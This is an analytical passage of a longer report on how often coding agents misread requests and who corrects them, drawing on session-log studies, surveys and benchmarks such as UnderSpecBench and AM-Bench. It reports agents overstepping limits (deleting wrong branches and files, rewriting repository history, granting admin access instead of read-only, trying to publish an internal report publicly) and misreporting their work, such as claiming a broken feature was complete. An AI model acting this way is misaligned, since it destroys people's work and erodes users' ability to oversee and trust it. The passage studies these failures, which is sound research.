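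For our purposes, the experiment was also too easy in one respect. A person can recognize a clearly dangerous command without knowing anything about the project, whereas deleting forty old branches looks like ordinary housekeeping. Developers working on their own code would have more context than the testers, but the error would be harder to spot. The 13.6% figure is decent evidence that people approve prompts without scrutiny in an unfamiliar setting where they have nothing at stake, but it's a poor estimate of how often a programmer would catch a misread request.

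Participants had better conditions and did better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. They knew what the assistant was supposed to do, and each request described the action in plain language. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

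Some of the approvals may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. Excluding that action, the participants still blocked only about 68% of the extra actions, even though the session had just 18 requests. Yan's study differs from Anthropic's in too many ways for us to say how much of the improvement came from context and how much from plain language.

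Neither study measured d, the chance of noticing a misreading in time, but we can use their results in the model to see what would follow if d were similar. The expected loss would fall from 30 minutes to 26 if d were 13.6%, and to about 12 if it were 59.6%. Even the smaller reduction, about 4 minutes per request, would outweigh the few seconds it takes to answer a prompt, though perhaps not if one request set off dozens of prompts.

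Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to bring the same care to approving their agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% said so, a difference small enough to be chance. A developer who reads every line an agent adds to a program may therefore still approve a command to delete a branch without checking it closely, and the deletion won't appear in the code under review.

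Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may also be more likely to read both diffs and approval prompts. The survey can't separate these explanations because it relied on developers' descriptions of their own behavior.

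Many users don't see the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, automatic approval contributed to 80 cases and uninformative prompts to 31. A user who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt the agent while it works or correct it afterwards.

### What plan review can restore

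A plan is closer to the script in the chat example. It sets out what the agent intends to do before anything has happened, and the user can answer in a sentence instead of only allowing or refusing. A participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues wanted this kind of chance to respond. The agent had gone through its whole task and produced something far from what the participant had in mind. The participant said they could have explained what they meant if the agent had stopped earlier.

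But a plan helps only if it states the choice that matters. The programmer could approve "Find the stale branches, then delete them" with Priya's branch still on the list, since "stale" is no clearer than "old". A plan to delete forty branches on the shared server that nobody has changed in ninety days, including eleven with unmerged work, would give the programmer a reason to stop. To write that plan, the agent has to inspect the repository first. It also has to recognize that the programmer might want to decide what "old" means, which the agent may otherwise treat as a detail of execution.

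## Who corrects misread requests in real coding sessions?

In logs of real coding sessions, developers still appear to do most of the correcting, usually after the agent has finished its turn. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of breakdowns between people and agents, includes this problem of users regaining control only after consequential actions are under way or complete.

Users of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, send few messages relative to the amount of work those messages start. Liu, Qiu and colleagues sampled 13 million sessions from June 2026 for *Agentic Coding in the Wild* and found an average of about 59 model calls per session.

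### Finding the breakdowns

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what developers object to. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. About 14,800 were chat histories that developers exported with SpecStory and published alongside their code between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. Around 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor and 8,300 on the command line.

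Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns revealed when the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. These included failures to do what the developer asked and failures to understand what the developer meant. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session as a whole, because an objection may only make sense in light of an earlier message. It wrote up every breakdown it found, with quotations, producing 29,896 records.

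The same model then checked each record against its quotations and rejected nearly half, leaving 16,118 episodes. More than half of the rejected records depended on information missing from the log, such as whether the agent had really edited a file. In most of the others, the model had flagged something as a problem that the developer never complained about. Two experts reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. They also rated how fully the method had covered 30 sessions, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

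| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
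| Got a command or tool call wrong | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about three episodes in ten have more than one label.

### Misread requests and broken constraints

Tang and colleagues trace 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, or about 12% of all episodes, to an underspecified instruction. In one example, a developer asks, "could we paginate?" The agent makes the page load more items as the user scrolls and calls this pagination. The developer, who apparently expected numbered pages or a "next" button, then asks how to get to the next page. The agent had picked a real meaning of an ambiguous word, as it might with "old" branches, and the developer learned of its choice by trying to use the result.

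Another developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides' proportions. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in widescreen landscape. This episode is labeled both misread intent and overscope, our term for what Tang and colleagues call self-initiated overreach. Nearly 40% of the overscope episodes also involved misread intent, and about a third of all episodes have at least one of the two labels.

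In the largest category of failures, the developer had already given the agent the information it needed, so a clarifying question wouldn't have helped. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval that developers had required.

The boundary between the categories is unclear, though. Tang and colleagues classify an agent's expansion of a minimal database change into a full migration as a constraint violation, but it could equally be called overscope. Their most serious printed example is harder to classify. A developer wanted to let users log in without a password, and the agent changed the cloud configuration, which recreated the store of user accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing users' data, and a later change would have deleted the store again. Tang and colleagues label the episode a constraint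 violation but also write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss was visible. If so, the first deletion looks more like a misread request, and only the second attempt ignored an objection the developer had already made.

In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's labels for what went wrong matched the experts' in 84% of cases, and those for the cause matched in 72%. The exact ratio of misread requests to broken constraints is therefore unreliable, but both are clearly common.

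### What did the breakdowns cost?

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% involved easily reversed damage to the code or a connected system, and 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent finalized a release without confirmation. In another, an agent rewrote a repository's history and deleted work the developer hadn't saved to it. The model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of cases, the lowest agreement in the study. When a second model reran the analysis on 500 sessions, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%.

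A small share of episodes can still account for much of the harm. If each of the other 16,107 episodes wasted five minutes, together they wasted about 1,340 hours. The 11 serious ones would match that total if they averaged about 122 hours each, or three working weeks. Recovering from the loss of a company's user accounts could easily take that long.

Tang and colleagues warn that the low rate of damage doesn't show that the agents are safe, because developers were correcting them the whole time. We saw the same problem with chat.

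Only 9.33% of the episodes have a visible resolution. Some of the others may also have been fixed, since people tend to report failures and move on without confirming that a fix worked. In 91.49% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after an explicit correction from the developer. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

Much of the 91.49% follows from the study's definition, which makes it a poor measure of how much agents need people. The study counts an episode only if a developer objected, so it leaves out any misreading that an agent noticed and fixed before the developer wrote anything. The figure therefore doesn't show how many misreadings agents catch by themselves.

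Agents corrected themselves most often after malformed commands, in about a fifth of what are presumably the resolved cases. A malformed command usually returns an error message, which gives the agent a reason to try again, but a misread request often doesn't, because a command that deletes the wrong forty branches still runs without error. Developers took over most often after overscope. Tang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since clicking "undo" is easier than describing which changes to remove.

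Correcting the agent once also didn't prevent later episodes in the same project. The next session in the same repository had an episode 52% of the time after a session with at least one, compared with 34% after a session with none. This doesn't prove that agents failed to carry corrections forward, because some projects may be harder and some developers may complain more.

### Editors and the command line

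Broken constraints made up almost half of the episodes on the command line and a third in editors, while faulty code was much more common in editors. The table shows only each type's share of episodes, and developers in editors objected far more often overall, with 13.2 episodes per 100 user messages against 5.1 on the command line. A rough calculation, multiplying these rates by the shares, suggests that command-line developers objected less often both to broken constraints (about 2.5 times per 100 messages, against 4.3 in editors) and to misread intent (about 1.2 against 3.7).

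Command-line developers may have had less to object to, because their sessions mostly came later and involved different agents and tasks. They may also have seen less of what the agent did. Tang and colleagues describe editor work as closer collaboration and command-line work as handing over broader tasks. A developer who watches each change appear in an editor has more chances to notice a misreading than one who comes back to a summary. We can't tell from the study which explanation matters more.

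Damage occurred in a similar share of episodes in both settings, about 9% in editors and 8% on the command line, but it spread further on the command line. There, 31% of damaging episodes affected the project beyond the code being worked on, compared with 13% in editors, and 8% reached outside systems, compared with 2%. For example, agents published the wrong page to a live website or saved work to the wrong branch. These wrong-target errors are harder to undo with a follow-up message than an edit to a file.

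The slope Tang and colleagues report amounts to a drop of about 12 episodes per 100 user messages between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents probably improved, but some of the drop may reflect the growing share of command-line sessions, where developers objected less. Tang and colleagues reran the trends for individual categories within each setting, but they don't report doing so for the overall rate.

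Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew as shares of the total, while misdiagnosis, overscope and faulty code shrank. The growth in constraint violations was statistically significant in both settings, but the growth in inaccurate self-reports was not significant in either setting alone. Misread intent showed no clear trend within either setting. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code, which tests can check, more than following a developer's constraints or reporting honestly.

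Inaccurate self-reports are a particular problem for anyone who corrects an agent afterwards, because the report may be all they read. One developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a feature was complete. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it gave a database error. Using the feature exposed the fault immediately, but few people would check whether an agent that reported "forty stale branches removed" had interpreted "stale" correctly.

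### How often do users step in?

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied individual user messages in the collection that supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data. The collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages by September 2026. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after the agent had finished a turn in about 46% of their messages and interrupted it mid-turn in 4.5%, which together make up about half of all messages.

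I use the 46% pushback rate from the latest and largest version of *SWE-chat*. Tang and colleagues quote 41%, from an earlier version of the paper. An earlier abstract gives only 6,000 sessions. The two versions cover different sets of sessions, and the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September within the newer one, so the difference isn't a sign that agents got worse.

Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, close to the 2% that Shaikh and colleagues found for chat models. The 3% seems to count only questions asked through the agent's dedicated tool, so it may miss questions in ordinary replies. Even so, users corrected the agent far more often than it asked them questions.

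The 46% counts corrections broadly, including reports that the code crashes, which may have nothing to do with a misread request, and changes of mind such as "on second thought, skip the tests". A small language model labelled the messages. On 100 hand-labelled messages, it agreed with people 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback. If all its errors ran in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

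Tang and colleagues found only 5.1 breakdowns per 100 user messages on the command line, even though thousands of their sessions came from SWE-chat. They required quoted evidence, dropped doubtful cases and tried to record each breakdown once, however many messages it took to sort out, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted every message that resisted or redirected the agent. The share of messages that correct a misread request is probably well below 46%, but neither study measures it directly. We therefore can't say whether people correct agents more often than they correct chat systems, where we estimated that corrections make up a tenth to a quarter of messages.

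Users pushed back after the agent had finished about ten times as often as they interrupted it. They often asked agents about existing code, so some of this pushback concerned explanations or other text, and those exchanges worked just like chat. Late correction also takes little effort when turns are short and edits are easy to undo. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, although one in a thousand took 55 minutes or more.

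Some users still caught the misreading early. One asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project, but it began running installation commands. The user interrupted and sent the same request again, word for word. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent had just presented a finished plan, though this step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. A few of these may be rejected plans that the log records as interruptions. Either way, the user could correct the agent before it changed any code, as in plan review.

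### Why do developers step in?

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, half of whom used coding agents daily. The typical respondent had used them for a year. The researchers recruited in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. They rejected most of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining respondents lived in the United States.

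The most common reason for stepping in, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. A wrong or overcomplicated approach led 54% to step in, and 51% did so because the agent had changed more than they requested. Fewer stepped in because the agent was about to change files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%). These are percentages of people, so they don't measure how often each problem occurred. Risky commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, or harder to notice in time.

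Many respondents also wanted some of this correction to happen earlier, with 57% wanting the agent to pause and check with them when instructions were ambiguous. That share was 66% among those who had stepped in over misunderstood tasks and 40% among those who had not. This fits the idea that people learn where they want an agent to stop by seeing it go wrong there.

Some users give up the chance to check an agent's actions before it takes them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent even more autonomy. More than half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

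### The misreadings nobody objected to

All these studies rely on someone noticing that something went wrong. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, by Potts and Sudhof (2026), separates visible failures, which the user notices and reacts to, from invisible ones, where the user doesn't react and may even thank the AI. In a mixed conversation, which contains both, a user might correct a factual error without noticing that the AI had dropped one of their requirements. Tang and colleagues counted only visible failures, so we can't work out from their results or the chat logs what share of misreadings people caught.

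This also affects the comparison between categories. A developer who told an agent not to touch the database will probably remember saying so and recognize the violation at once, but someone who never specified what "old" meant has no such rule to check the result against. Tang and colleagues say that constraint violations and overscope naturally draw complaints, while minor coding errors more often go unmentioned because developers fix them by hand. Constraint violations (38%) could therefore outnumber misread intent (27%) partly because they are easier to notice.

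The records that Tang and colleagues rejected suggest that a count of objections may miss some failures. In about 2,700 of them, the model labeled the agent's behavior a misunderstanding of the developer's intent, but the quoted evidence contained no correction. In about 2,060 more, it flagged an action that the developer hadn't requested but didn't complain about. Many of these developers may have been happy with the result, and rejecting the records was reasonable for a study of visible breakdowns. But if half were real failures, they would add about 2,400 cases to the roughly 5,300 episodes of misread intent or overscope in the final data.

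Developers also reject work without telling the agent. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code agents produced survived into the version that users saved to the repository. Users removed or left out most of the rest. They often do this without explanation, and the reason may be a misreading, a bug or a change of plan. SWE-chat may not include sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, because its logs reach the public repository only when the user saves some of the work. Some requests never reach an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers said they did a task themselves when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort.

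The branch deletion could be missing from all of these counts. Suppose the programmer has forgotten about Priya's billing work, reads that the agent has removed forty stale branches, and thanks it. Priya discovers the loss when she returns from leave, perhaps weeks after the session ended. The log contains a short request, an action that looks reasonable, and the programmer's thanks. A second model checking the log for misreadings would need to know Priya's plans to recognize this one, and like the agent, it has no access to them.

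## Which missing details lead agents to the wrong target or too wide an action?

Session logs can't show which missing detail caused an agent's mistake, because the task, the project and the wording all change from one session to the next, and often nobody wrote down what the user wanted. In an experiment, researchers can set the right answer beforehand and change only the wording. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. Its tasks come from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, where people routinely delete branches, roll back releases and silence alerts.

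The benchmark has 69 task families, each modelled on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behavior of a real tool. For each family, the researchers wrote one fully specified request by hand and made 31 variants by swapping phrases, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same across all 32 versions.

UnderSpecBench has three scales, which roughly match the action, target and scope that a request can leave open. Clarity of intent has four levels, from a plainly stated action to a vague one, and the vaguer levels also add hints that the system is live. Certainty of target also has four, from a full, unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects. Blast radius has two levels, with the same operation set either somewhere contained or on a shared or production system, where a mistake affects other people and is hard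 to undo.

In one of the families, the user asks the agent to delete stale branches. In invented wording, the most explicit request on the target scale might be "Delete the merged branch login-test-march." The next might call it "the March login test branch", the one after that "the old login branch", and the vaguest "the old one". The repository contains the same branches each time, including a colleague's unfinished login-rewrite, and the correct action is always to delete only login-test-march.

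A scoring program compares the changes made during the run with a list of what the agent should have changed and a list of what it should have left alone. If only the branch login-test-march is gone, the run is a safe success. If the agent deleted login-rewrite instead, the run is scored as a wrong target. Overscope means the operation was broader or more destructive than the job needed, such as force-deleting the right branch when an ordinary delete would do. A run can count as both wrong target and overscope, for instance if the agent deletes every branch with "login" in its name.

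Ji and colleagues tested five configurations, all with permission prompts switched off. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode harness, and also ran Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex.

### What a vague target did

| Runs in which the agent acted | Target fully named | Target vaguest |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Overscope only | 22.5% | 16.3% |
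| Wrong target only | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Both | 8.9% | 70.7% |

I calculated the bottom three rows. Ji and colleagues report that wrong targets rose from 9.6% to 75.1% of these runs and overscope from 31.4% to 87.0%. Every run in which the agent acted is either a safe success or a violation of some kind, so the overlap follows from those totals.

Overscope rose from 31.4% to 87.0% when agents didn't know the target, but the whole increase comes from runs that also hit the wrong object. Overscope by itself became slightly less common. Touching something that belongs to another owner can count as both errors, so much of the rise is probably the same mistake counted twice.

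The 8.6% also needs careful reading, because if "the old one" fits several branches, an agent that goes ahead is guessing, and skill with Git can't tell it which branch the user meant. When agents acted at this level, about a quarter of the runs touched no wrong object, which is what blind guessing among four equally likely candidates would produce. The agent's error is to act at all. Agents did act somewhat less often as the target became vaguer, on 70.9% of requests with a fully named target and 59.5% of the vaguest ones. Even counting the runs in which they stopped, wrong targets rose from about 7% to about 45% of all runs.

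Unclear intent did less harm. As intent became less clear, safe success fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which the agent acted, and wrong targets rose from 31.9% to 50.4%. Wrong targets were common even when the intent was plain because each level of intent pools all four levels of target. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents can recover from loose wording about the action when only one object fits the request. That seems right to me, since "sort out login-test-march" leaves the agent fewer ways to go wrong than "delete the old one". But the requests with less clear intent also contain more production hints, so the results don't show the effect of vague wording about the action alone.

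A larger blast radius made almost no difference. Agents acted on 65.5% of the contained requests and 64.0% of those that placed the operation on a shared or production system, and when they acted, they did about equally well on both. Unlike the callers to directory enquiries, these agents took no more care when an error would do more damage. However, the blast radius scale had only two levels, which makes it a weaker test than the other two scales.

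### How often did agents overstep?

In their abstract, Ji and colleagues write that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary. The body of the paper shows that this range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. Claude Code with Haiku, for example, acted in 48.4% of its runs and violated at least one boundary in 27.0% of them all, which is 55.8% of the runs in which it acted.

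Which system looks worst also depends on whether the rate of overstepping is calculated over all runs or only those in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in 46.3% of all its runs, far more than any other configuration. This was because it acted rather than stopping in 83% of its runs; when it acted, it was no more likely to overstep than Claude Code with Haiku. For someone choosing an agent to run unattended, the rate over all runs is more useful because the amount of damage depends on it.

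The percentages in the table above also reflect DeepSeek-v4's behavior more than any other model's. The unweighted average of the five configurations' action rates is 57%, but the pooled rate is about 65%. If the other four configurations contributed equally, DeepSeek-v4 must have supplied over two-fifths of the scored runs and more than half of those in which an agent acted.

Many of the oversteps may have looked like success to a user who checked only the requested result, such as whether the stale branch was gone. The paper defines "under completion" as a run in which the agent neither did the job nor overstepped, but the published rates are too high for that definition, since safe success, oversteps and under completion add up to 115% for Claude Code. The rates would make sense if under completion included every run in which the agent didn't perform the intended action. On that reading,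 the agent also did what the user had asked in about 39% to 54% of oversteps, depending on the configuration.

### One object or a shared system

The damage also depended on what the agent was changing. Most of the tasks concern one self-contained object, such as a branch, a tag or a build folder. In others, the agent has to work through a mechanism that many things depend on. To silence one known alert, for example, it might edit alerting rules that other teams also use.

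Ji and colleagues divide the tasks into nine areas. In the seven that mostly involve bounded objects, overscope ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%, apparently as a share of all runs. It was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Safe success in those two areas was 16.6% and 12.6%, compared with 24% to 35% in the other seven.

Agents also stopped less often on deployment and infrastructure tasks. A run can't be both a safe success and overscope, so adding the two rates gives a minimum for how often agents acted. That minimum is 76% for deployment and 90% for infrastructure, compared with about 65% across the benchmark. Part of the gap in overscope therefore comes from agents being more willing to act on shared systems, where we would most want them to hesitate.

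I would treat the explanation as a good hypothesis. The researchers sorted the areas by this property but didn't vary it, and the areas differ in other ways. For example, Git was a real program, while the deployment tools were imitations because the real services were too heavy for the test containers. The paper also lists seven task families under infrastructure, but its discussion of limitations mentions only three, so the 77.2% may be based on very few tasks. Still, it is sensible practical advice to keep a person in the loop when an agent works on routing, capacity or alerts, even if the request sounds local.

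This result is consistent with the flat result for blast radius, because the blast-radius scale changed only the wording of the request and not the task. Agents largely ignored the warning in the wording, and how far a mistake could spread depended on the system they were working on.

### When nobody states the limit

The blast-radius scale describes how much is at stake, not how much the agent is allowed to do, so UnderSpecBench is less informative about missing scope than about missing targets. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested scope more directly. In one scenario, a user asks for a casual tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are obvious junk, two belong to the project, and one, .env.old, looks like junk but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products shown with this task deleted .env.old.

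Qu and colleagues tested the effect of a stated limit by running 76 scenarios twice in Claude Code, once with text setting out what the user consented to and once without it, keeping everything else identical. When the consent text was missing, the number of runs with out-of-scope actions rose from none to 13 of 76 (17.1%) with GLM-4.6 as the underlying model, and the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

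The size of this effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. When they varied four other features of the scenarios at the same time, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Another model in the consent-free condition scored 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another. The direction is consistent, but I wouldn't count on one sentence about scope to prevent a sixth of an agent's mistakes.

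The harness mattered more. Across the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code across the models tested, so doing less work doesn't explain its lower rate. *SNARE* (2026) extended this research to 10,000 runs and found unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. But its method searches for scenarios that bring out the behavior, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary work.

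Unstated limits had a much larger effect in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models. *AM-Bench* took 48 tasks and made either the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or left them out. Context includes the files and data sources the agent should use, so it covers what we have been calling the target. Every version was run three times with each pairing of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all.

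| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

In AM-Bench, a missing goal or missing context mostly kept agents from finishing the task. This can be consistent with UnderSpecBench, where agents went ahead and changed the wrong thing, because the two benchmarks are scored differently. An AM-Bench agent that picks the wrong data source fails to finish the task but doesn't necessarily break any limit. Some unfinished runs also ended with a question that nobody answered.

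When constraints were missing, the agents finished as many tasks as before, but almost always did something that the full request ruled out. This is the hardest kind of failure for users to notice, because the work is complete and nothing about it suggests a problem.

The 4.7% comes from a harsh test, though, because Huang and colleagues held agents to limits nobody had told them about and gave them tools that broke those limits. A new employee given such a tool might well use it. Under our definitions, these failures are closer to overscope, since a constraint violation requires a limit the user stated. When the limit was ambiguous rather than missing, agents kept within it in 46.6% of runs.

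Leaving out a limit therefore made results about 94 percentage points worse in AM-Bench and between 3 and 17 points worse in the tests by Qu and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from how strongly each task encourages the agent to overstep. Qu and colleagues included only tasks that an agent could complete without overstepping, and the dangerous files in their tests often look dangerous. The harm from a missing limit depends on what the agent can access, so there is no general figure for it.

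### Doing too much on a clear request

Even when the request fully named the target, UnderSpecBench agents went too far in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. Some of those requests were vague about the action, and the paper doesn't give a separate figure for fully explicit requests, so we can't say how often agents would still go too far if the user specified everything.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some agents do more than they were asked even when the instructions are plain. The benchmark gave agents jobs in real repositories, such as writing one function, deleting a file at a given path, or moving a function to another file. On the file tasks, GPT-5 deleted at least one file that the job didn't call for in 16.5% of cases in OpenHands and in 24% in another harness, smolagents. When asked to write the body of a function in OpenHands, it changed the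 function's existing description 59% of the time.

Wrongly deleting a file is more serious than rewording a description, which anyone can restore. Some of the deletions involve a misidentified target, not just too wide an action. For example, one type of file task asks the agent to find and remove the file that doesn't belong in a folder, and the agent may pick the wrong one. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 largely avoided these failures on the function-writing tasks, altering the description 2% of the time and deleting nothing it shouldn't have.

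The request was clear, so making it more precise wouldn't have prevented most of the edits to descriptions. A person reading the change before accepting it could have caught them, and so could a harness rule that locks everything outside the function body.

### Pressing on when the answer is one look away

Agents that operate a desktop by clicking and typing behave in much the same way. The benchmark in *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) includes 30 tasks with ambiguous or missing details. In one, the user says that a script in the current folder organizes files and asks the agent to run it, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name and ran it without reading it, and the script deleted all the files.

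Across nine models, agents showed an intention to press ahead in this way on an average of 74.0% of the ambiguous tasks and carried it out on 42.6%. GPT-5 showed the intention on 86.6% and carried it out on 50.0%, compared with 56.7% and 46.7% for Claude Opus 4. Two small open models carried it out less than a quarter of the time, but Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to limited skill, since both showed the intention about as often as the other models.

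The percentages don't measure how often an ordinary request would go wrong. The researchers refined their tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably drew out the behavior, and a language model judged the results with hints about what to look for. But the script example, unlike UnderSpecBench, shows an agent that could have found the missing detail itself. When "the old one" fits several branches, only the user may know which one is meant. In the folder, the agent could have opened both scripts and seen that one of them deleted everything.

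An agent can find the missing detail about the folder by looking before it acts, but for the one about the branch, it has to ask or have a human reader supply it. Priya's branch involved both kinds of missing detail, since an agent could find her unmerged work by looking but not her plan to return. Agents may also fail to notice that a detail is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell well-specified software requests from underspecified ones.

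### How far do these results carry?

UnderSpecBench tested small models and one larger model that wasn't the strongest available. AM-Bench gives some reason to doubt that better models would guess less. Of the five models it tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best when the request was complete and worst, on average, when it was incomplete. Every model scored zero on the combined measure when the constraints were missing.

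OpenAI reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss or making unauthorized transactions. OpenAI's developer guide also describes the model as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome, which the agents in these benchmarks failed to do. Both claims are OpenAI's own, and none of the experiments described here included Astra.

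UnderSpecBench's mix of requests is also artificial. It gives equal weight to all 32 versions of a task, so three-quarters of its prompts don't fully name their target. Nobody knows what that share is in real work. Developers also tend to have a history with their agents, so "the old one" may be clear to an agent that discussed the branch with them two messages earlier.

Ji and colleagues call their rates a lower bound for agents working without confirmation. I find that hard to follow, because they also point out that real deployments have richer context and human approval, both of which should make errors rarer. The rates look more like results from a deliberately hard case, useful for comparing different kinds of missing detail.

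None of these experiments included a person who read the agent's interpretation before it acted. They show that m, the chance in our earlier model that a system misreads a request, rises steeply when the target is vague. They don't measure d, the chance that a reader would notice in time. Measuring the reader's contribution would require giving the same 2,208 prompts to a chat model that only proposes commands, letting people who know the system correct the commands, and counting what they ran.

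## Which destructive incidents would a reader have prevented?

In most of the real incidents, as in the benchmarks, nobody read the command and objected before it ran, but we can often work out what a reader would have seen.

The documented cases fall roughly into four kinds. In the first, the request was ambiguous. In the second, the request was clear, but nobody had told the agent a fact it needed. In the third, the agent broke an explicit rule. In the fourth, the agent apparently knew what the user wanted but was wrong about the system, so its command had an unintended effect.

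An incident counts as preventable here if someone who knew the project could have caught the mistake by reading the agent's next step before it ran. This test is generous, because people often approve commands without reading them closely. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, Claude Code took an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that caused harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database (one that serves real customers).

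### Vague requests and missing context

Most clear cases of ambiguous wording come from inside Anthropic. In one case from its log of agent misbehavior, an agent deleted remote Git branches after what the company calls a misinterpreted instruction. This seems to be the source of the "clean up old branches" example. Anthropic doesn't say how many branches the agent deleted or whether anyone restored them. A developer who meant only the branches on their own machine could have caught the mistake by reading the command, because Git uses a different command to delete branches on a server. A colleague's branch would have been harder to spot if the command contained only a pattern and no names.

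In another example adapted from the log, a user of a shared computing cluster said "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic notes that the job could have belonged to someone else. To catch any mistake, the user would only have needed to see the job's name before the agent acted.

Anthropic also describes the branch deletion as overeager, its term for an agent that understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. That differs from misinterpreting the instruction, and the published entry is too short to show which happened. A clarifying question would have helped if the agent didn't know which branches the user meant, but if it knew and went further anyway, it needed a limit on its actions.

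There are few clear cases of missing context. The closest is another Anthropic incident, in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic mentions no instruction to keep the report private, but an employee would probably have assumed that it should stay private. An automated check blocked the attempt, and a person who saw the public address could have blocked it too.

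Such cases may be scarce because the person who made the request may never hear of the loss, as with Priya's branch, so nobody writes a post about it.

### Explicit rules

In one of Anthropic's internal cases, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action before it caused harm.

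"Read-only" is a very clear limit. Claude may have ignored it or misunderstood what the role allowed, and Anthropic doesn't say which. A reader who knew the cloud provider's roles would have seen the problem immediately, but anyone else would have seen a command that granted access, as they had asked.

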